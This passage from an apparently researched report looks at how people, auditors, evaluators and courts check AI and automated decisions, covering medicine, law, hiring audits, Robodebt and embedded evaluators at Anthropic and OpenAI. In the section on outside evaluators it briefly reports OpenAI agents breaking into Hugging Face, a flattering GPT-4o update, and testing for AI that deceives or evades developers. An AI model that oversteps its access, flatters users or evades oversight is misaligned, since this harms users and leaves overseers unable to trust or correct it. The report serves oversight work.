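The reviewer should therefore stop after

V = κ × ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − R)

Checking a model's outputs takes more time than it saves if the model's error rate is below a threshold, q₀. If checking an output takes 5 minutes on average, fixing an error takes 10, and a missed error wastes 600, then q₀ is 0.85%.

| Drafts that contain an error | Best checking time | Drafts that still contain an error afterwards |
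|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

When the model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer saves eight minutes a draft, but the people who use the drafts see as many errors as before. The organisation could reduce that number by making errors quicker for the reviewer to find, for instance by linking each figure to its source.

Trusting the model too much loses more time than it saves. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% will check for less than a minute and let 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. That saves about 12 minutes of review per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. In Lijo's test, an AI reviewer checked less and missed more when it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were. People may behave differently. The formula also assumes that people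 search as well for rare errors as for common ones, which Wolfe's experiment contradicts.

### Designs that help reviewers

Reviewers can reach their own view before they see the AI's. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for training doctors in which trainees must explain their reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendation. The reviewer then has something to compare the AI's answer with, but has to do much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

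Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each doctor first answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer to each with its sources, and could then change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The doctors benefited from the AI but were a poor check on it. The published counts imply that the AI's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, or 34%. In all 31, the doctor had started with the right answer and kept it. In another 44, the doctor also started with a wrong answer, and none of them reached the right one. The doctors also finished with a wrong answer 67 times when the AI was right. Accepting every AI answer unread would have been 87.5% accurate, better than the doctors achieved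 with its help. But these doctors had no patient to examine and no records to consult, so they lacked the independent information that makes a reviewer useful.

Sources made wrong answers more persuasive. Doctors who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in 23 of 25 when none of the sources seemed to support it. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Liu and colleagues write that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. A source helps most if the reviewer can quickly see whether it supports the claim.

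Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases, again with planted errors in three. Half of the doctors were told how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test and saw a red, amber or green light beside each recommendation. Three other language models set the colour by rating the recommendation's accuracy. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two aids helped. A green light could also do harm, because models often share mistakes and might all approve a wrong recommendation.

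Another design sends only uncertain cases to people. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and the 200 with the lowest confidence scores include 35 of the errors. A reviewer who hurries through all 1,000 and notices 40% of the errors catches 20. If the same reviewer spends five times as long on each of the 200 and notices 70% of the errors there, they catch about 25. The reviewer also meets an error in about one case in six instead of one in twenty, which makes it easier to stay alert. However, nobody looks at the 15 errors in the other 800 outputs. An organisation should therefore also review a random sample of those outputs to check whether high confidence scores are reliable.

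Organisations can also plant errors in everyday work to measure their reviewers. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener notices them, and then reveals that they were fake. This also gives screeners feedback and makes the targets less rare. A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. If the reviewer misses a planted error, the system has to remove it before it reaches a customer.

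Feedback may help reviewers. In the coding study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could also explain the rise.

### Radiologists and AI as one system

The strongest evidence for a well-designed combination of people and AI comes from breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to a system in which an AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas. Sánchez reports these results:

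| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI system also cut the number of readings by 44%. The second row of the table matters because screening could find more cancers overall and still miss more of the dangerous ones. Women in the AI group had slightly fewer cancers between screenings. That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers could rule out a meaningful increase. The trial didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

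MASAI tested the AI, the radiologists and the rule for dividing work between them as one system, so it gives no catch rate for the radiologists alone. A health service deciding whether to adopt the system doesn't need one. The trial covered one AI product in one national programme, and results may differ for other products or programmes.

Combining people with AI has worked less well in open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone. Sánchez suggests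 that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

### Laws that require a human

Many laws require human oversight without requiring evidence that it works. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, because they can't reliably tell good outputs from bad ones, and that the policies make things worse by giving agencies and the public a false sense of security. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the official takes the blame that belongs to whoever chose the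 algorithm.

Green wants institutions to oversee algorithms instead of leaving the task to individual officials. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then get a chance to review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

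These rules answer part of Green's criticism, since they cover skill and authority and put duties on the organisations as well as the overseer. But awareness of automation bias is a weak protection. The doctors in Qazi's first trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still followed bad advice. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation could appoint a qualified person, give them a stop button and never find out whether they notice errors.

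One reply to Green is that even an unreliable reviewer catches some errors. Catching 40% of them is useful if the reviewer seldom spoils good outputs and nobody relaxes other checks as a result. The legal scholar Johann Laux offers a second reply. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but concludes that the law should build in checks on them. MASAI supports a third reply, that people and AI can work well together if someone designs the arrangement carefully and tests it.

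None of these replies justifies requiring a human reviewer and nothing more, and Green doesn't argue for removing people altogether. The experiments support Green's view that oversight needs evidence that it works. European regulators could move towards this standard by interpreting "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring data, such as the share of planted errors that an organisation's reviewers catch.

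### Invented cases in court

Lawyers are in a good position to review AI output, yet some have filed documents that cite court cases a chatbot invented. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline. The lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and accepted its answer that the case was real. A colleague signed the filing without checking the citations. About two weeks later, in March 2023, the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 that June.

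Looking up a citation in a legal database takes a minute or two and exposes almost any invented case, but neither lawyer did it. The airline's lawyers checked the citations because they had an independent source and a strong reason to find mistakes. They caught the error before it affected a ruling, but only after it had used up the court's time and their client's money.

Such filings have since become common. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions dealing with AI-invented material had passed 500 cases by November 2025. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed and those that a careful lawyer removed before filing, so it shows that many lawyers skip the check, but not what share do.

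### The Chinese ship

A more dangerous error nearly got past every check in the US military. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and that an analyst had wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related.

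*US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation. By then, the error had passed the analyst, who was best placed to question it, and reached commanders who were planning to act on it. Once a report has circulated widely, later readers may assume someone else has verified it. The safest time to check the AI's account of the cargo against independent evidence was before the analyst shared the report.

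## Outside evaluators, auditors and regulators

Outside checks on AI work best when the checker has an independent source and something to gain from finding a mistake. The airline's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had both, and they caught the invented cases. Staff who test a model and managers who approve it work for an organisation that wants to sell or use it, so an outside evaluator should be someone who loses nothing if the launch is late.

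Outside evaluators, auditors and regulators differ mainly in their powers. An evaluator tests a model, or reviews a company's evidence about it, by agreement with the company. An auditor checks the model or the company against a defined standard. A regulator acts under a law, and may be able to demand documents, impose fines or take a product off the market. Many so-called AI audits are evaluations, because nobody has written a standard to check against.

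An outsider can also compare companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran the same exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. A company's own staff can't examine a rival's unreleased models, so they can't tell whether those models share a weakness found in their own.

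Outsiders may question a definition that insiders take for granted. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, cite research by Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that many American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because its developers had trained it to predict medical spending, which was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. Comparing its predictions with actual spending would not have revealed this error.

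But outside evaluators often get too little access, and get it too late. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive or evade their developers, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, they often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo argues that tests at that stage could not have caught problems like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and evaluators can't check those by testing the model.

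Outsiders are also slow. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within five days of releasing it, before most outside reviews could have finished. An outsider would have had a better chance of preventing that error by examining OpenAI's release rules months earlier and noticing that no test measured sycophancy.

### What a useful audit needs

Suppose the vendor of the invented hospital's sepsis model hires an auditor. The auditor first needs access to individual patients' results, or the beta-blocker problem will stay hidden. Gomez and colleagues point out that deeper access makes an audit more informative but increases the risk of leaks. Their options for limiting that risk include giving different auditors different levels of access and using a "clean room", a closed environment where they can examine sensitive material.

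The auditor also needs a standard that the model could fail, such as "catches at least 60% of sepsis cases in every medication group", rather than a vague one like "safe and effective". Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, complained that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She also warned that an evaluator who tests only a model can miss the effect of the surrounding software, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

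Auditors must be free to publish their findings. If ten vendors commission audits and the four that fail keep their reports private, hospitals will see only six good reports and may conclude that audited models are reliable.

The auditor's income shouldn't depend on the verdict either. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

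Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment shows that auditors can report much more honestly under different rules, but because it changed several things at once, it can't show whether random assignment, payment or repeat measurements mattered most.

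Finally, somebody has to be obliged to act on an audit's findings. The sepsis auditor can't change the model's threshold or switch the model off, so if the vendor and the hospital both file the report and carry on, any errors it identified will continue.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work on those terms. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, and that their access to internal tools was similar to that of Anthropic's own risk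 assessors.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of their respective agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
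|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and approved employees | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can remove from reports | Material in set categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
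| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than its chief executive promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,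 and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Conversations with employees matter because employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for. Apollo, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of remarks that are true but embarrassing.

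Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but thinks the terms fall well short of the promise. The four partners have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

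### What METR found, and what it could publish

The work at Anthropic has already produced findings that readers could not have reached from the company's public documents. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version of the same report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

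METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was a disagreement about a company's assessment of its models rather than an error in a deployed model. It mattered because Anthropic uses such assessments to decide when its models need closer scrutiny, and they influence which safeguards a company uses.

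METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's conclusions but discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the set categories in the October announcement. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but readers can't judge whether every redaction was necessary. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

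The amount of work was also modest. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, and held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules for accountants. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted.

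METR's published disagreements are some evidence against the first complaint. Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) judged that part of another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. An evaluator that wanted only to please the company would be unlikely to have published that. But nobody knows how many other problems a larger or more distant team would have found.

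The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but examiners have legal authority and a bank can't dismiss them. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee's members have influence, but the published terms don't require them to act on the findings. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

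### Audits and assessments required by law

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. No other American state has such a requirement. Developers will not be able to skip the next audit because they disliked the findings of the last one. How much the audits reveal will depend on details like those tested in Gujarat, especially who chooses the auditors and whether anyone checks their work.

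The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system can be sold. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices.

For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical documents with the requirements, and confirms that the AI system's design process and planned monitoring match those documents. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the European symbol of conformity. A substantial change to the AI system requires a new assessment.

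Certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, must be assessed by a "notified body", an outside organisation designated by a national authority, unless the company selling them has fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products that already need an outside assessment, including many medical devices, goes through that existing process. In Europe, the invented hospital's sepsis model would therefore probably need an outside assessment, but software that rejects job applicants usually wouldn't. Providers generally choose and pay their notified body, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. National authorities can demand documents later and order an unsafe system off the market.

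These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and a year later to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Researchers therefore can't yet use European experience to judge whether conformity assessment reduces errors.

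Several regulators can oversee a system without any one of them following it from approval into use. Conteh and colleagues describe how American hospitals deal with one agency that reviews medical devices, another that certifies health record software, a third that sets conditions for public insurance payments, and others responsible for privacy and deceptive claims, but no single body responsible for a system throughout its life. The 22 studies in their review pointed to inconsistencies between approval before sale and performance afterwards, and to too little continuous monitoring.

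### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City provides the best field evidence on mandatory AI audits. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring or promotion decision unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

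For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and required notices, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The students found published audits for 18 of the 391 employers, or about 5%, but this isn't the law's compliance rate. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might have one that the law doesn't cover, or might be breaking the law. It might also have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The 18 audits would mean 45% compliance if 40 employers had used covered tools, but 9% if 200 had.

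Employers also have much discretion over whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. An outsider can't see how much weight the recruiters really give the score, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that they may follow it even when they officially have the last word.

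Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because people can learn so little from the absence of a report. The published reports are also hard to interpret, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. An employer whose tool treats men and women very differently has a reason to conclude that it doesn't, so the tools with published audits may be less biased than the rest.

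Even if every employer complied, the audits would miss most of the errors that hiring tools make. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 30% of women and 40% of men, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio. The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity but leave out age and disability. They also don't measure whether the tool picks suitable candidates. A program that chose applicants at random would usually get a ratio close to 1.

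A regulator can miss violations by not checking a company, or by checking it and not finding them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies, so the law's coverage doesn't explain the difference. If all 17 were real, the department had detected about 6% of them. The department also relied heavily on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

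New York's audit requirement had a narrow standard and weak enforcement, and employers could largely decide whether to take part. Its results are therefore good evidence that requiring an audit doesn't ensure that one happens, but not that audits in general don't work.

### The argument over compulsory audits

Supporters of compulsory audits point to finance and aviation. Investors can rely on a company's accounts partly because an outside auditor has examined them, and the United States has required these audits of listed companies since the 1930s. Airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. Without such checks, a company that cut corners would have an advantage over careful competitors, and the same is true of AI.

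Both industries also show how such checks can fail. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from it for consulting and other services than for the audit. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. In aviation, the American regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Critics of AI audits expect AI auditors to become dependent on their clients in the same way, and probably sooner, because so few people have the skills to do the work. A small firm with one large AI developer as its main client would find it hard to write a damning report.

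The results from Gujarat suggest that the rules make auditors dependent on the companies they audit, and that governments can change those rules. Assigning auditors and rechecking their work would be easier for a few large AI developers than for thousands of employers, although it might be hard to find enough qualified auditors with no ties to the developers.

Critics also worry about box-ticking. Gomez and colleagues found that AI developers' outside assurance mostly consists of tests of particular capabilities and safeguards, plus general security certificates. A certificate can be accurate without showing whether the company follows its own release rules. A compulsory audit could make box-ticking worse if it only required the auditor to confirm that certain documents exist. Auditors are less likely to tick boxes if they must test some cases themselves, as the technicians in Gujarat did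 when they repeated the measurements.

Cost is a stronger objection for small firms than for large ones. A $100,000 audit would take a tenth of the annual revenue of a company that earns $1 million, but a negligible share of the revenue of a developer that earns billions. Illinois avoids most of this problem by covering only large developers. But exempting every small firm would leave gaps, because one small vendor's hiring tool may screen applicants for hundreds of employers. A single audit of that vendor, with results for each employer, would be cheaper than hundreds of separate ones.

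No published study appears to have linked audits of AI to fewer errors in real use. The closest evidence concerns commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that three companies' programs misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had released new versions, and the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

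Those results suggest that publicly naming companies made them fix a specific fault. But the second test used the same photographs as the first, so the companies could have improved more on that test than in ordinary use. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier versions for comparison, either. A stronger study would follow the Gujarat design. New York could randomly assign some employers an auditor whom the city pays and whose work it rechecks, let the others hire their own, and compare how often each group's tools wrongly reject qualified applicants.

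## Appeals, complaints and incident reports

When a hiring tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant can appeal to the employer, but an appeal corrects only that decision. Comparing complaints can reveal a wider fault, such as the tool rejecting everyone with a gap in their employment. An incident report passes that finding to a regulator or to other employers, who can then look for the same fault. These steps come too late to prevent the first applicant's rejection, but they can prevent later errors.

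### What an appeal needs

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims unemployment benefit for the second half. A government computer divides the $26,000 by 26 and assigns $1,000 of income to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student truthfully reported earning nothing. It then sends the student a demand for repayment.

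The student needs to know that a computer made the decision, because otherwise they may assume that an official has looked at their payslips. They also need reasons specific enough to reveal a mistake and let them dispute it, such as "we divided your annual income by 26" rather than "your income does not match our records". Whoever decides the appeal must be free to reject the calculation. The agency should stop collecting the money until the appeal is decided, or the student may pay and forget about it. Somebody also has to find out how many other people's incomes the computer averaged.

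The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, recommended much of this, including a clear path to review, plain explanations on departments' websites of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules so that independent experts could examine them. A notice on a website is weaker than one in the letter demanding money, because the student will read the letter. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle people affected by certain high-risk systems to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.

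### Three failures in public benefits

The student is invented, but Australia's Robodebt scheme used this calculation to claim back welfare payments, and a Michigan system called MiDAS did much the same to people who had claimed unemployment insurance. Dutch parents faced a different error in their childcare benefits and had as much trouble getting anyone to correct it.

| | MiDAS (Michigan) | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) |
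|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Spread quarterly earnings evenly over weeks and treated mismatches as fraud | Spread annual income evenly over fortnights and treated mismatches as debts | Reclaimed a whole year's benefit for small mistakes and treated groups of parents as suspects |
| People affected | About 40,000 | About 433,000 | Tens of thousands |
| Early warning | April 2015: claimants and a trade union sued | December 2014: internal legal advice | 2009: the government's lawyer advised judging each case individually |
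| Stopped | August 2015 | November 2019 | October to December 2019 |
| Who stopped it | The state agency, during the lawsuit | The federal government, after advice from its Solicitor-General | The highest administrative court, then the cabinet |

The Michigan number comes from the news outlet Bridge Michigan, and the Australian number comes from a Federal Court judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The main Dutch source is *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry report from the House of Representatives of the States General.

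In Michigan, many people never got a real chance to appeal. MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the online accounts of people it flagged. Some of them had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their accounts. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud and demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund, after the deadline for an appeal had passed.

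The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated decisions and found that 93% were wrong. Congressman Sander Levin then called on the state to re-examine all the others (Michigan Public, 2016). In May 2017, the agency announced that it was working through about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed in 2017 (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

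A small random check would have exposed the problem much earlier. If 93% of decisions were wrong, an official who re-examined 50 of them in the first month would have found about 46 errors, without waiting for anyone to appeal. Michigan agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action.

### 431 rulings that changed nothing

Australians could appeal against Robodebt decisions, and they often won. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that officials used to investigate mismatches by hand, often asking employers for more information. Under Robodebt they left it to welfare recipients to disprove the computer's figure. Between 2016 and 2022 an appeals tribunal made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging and about 114 accepting it, so it questioned averaging in about 79% of these cases. However, it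 made only about one such decision for every 1,000 people whom the scheme accused. In the terms used for other layers, detection was good, but coverage was tiny and action hardly went beyond the individual case.

The department could ignore these rulings because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Carney had invited the department to the hearing and asked it legal questions, but it didn't attend and left two of the questions unanswered. It then decided not to challenge the ruling, didn't mention it in later cases, and kept averaging. A challenge would have moved the dispute to a level of the tribunal that usually publishes its decisions. In May 2018 somebody in the department recommended against challenging another ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the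 public arena".

The department argued in its defence that tribunal members disagreed with one another. Such disagreement is a real difficulty with appeals, because one member's decision doesn't settle the law for everyone. That was a reason to seek an authoritative ruling, but the department avoided getting one.

Senior staff also failed to keep track of the rulings. The New Daily's *official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports the evidence of the manager of the appeals branch, who had not read a key decision and said that nobody could read all 13,000 that the tribunal made each year. That is true, but a clerk could have recorded in a word or two why the department lost each case, and the record would soon have shown that many of the losses were due to averaging.

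Complaints did not stop Robodebt either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, opened an inquiry and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. The Ombudsman's recommendations were mostly about clearer letters, support for vulnerable people and better use of complaints. A follow-up report in April 2019 found significant progress on them, while the unlawful scheme was still running. An agency can carry out an overseer's recommendations and still make the same error if the overseer has misidentified the error.

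The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful and while a test case was before the Federal Court. By then it had recovered about A$751 million. It settled a class action for A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission later uncovered documents the claimants had never seen, which led to a second settlement with up to A$475 million more in compensation. Beach expects the scheme's administrator to finish paying the individually assessed claims by July 2028, thirteen years after Robodebt began.

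### Dutch parents and the courts

In the Netherlands, the courts upheld the error for years. If parents failed to pay part of their own contribution to childcare, or left out a signature, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. The government's lawyer had advised in 2009 that it could reclaim less and should judge each case on its merits, though he also thought the strict approach could be defended. The authority chose the strict approach, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted it until October 2019. A parent could appeal to that court and get the same reading of the law at every level, so the extra levels added little protection.

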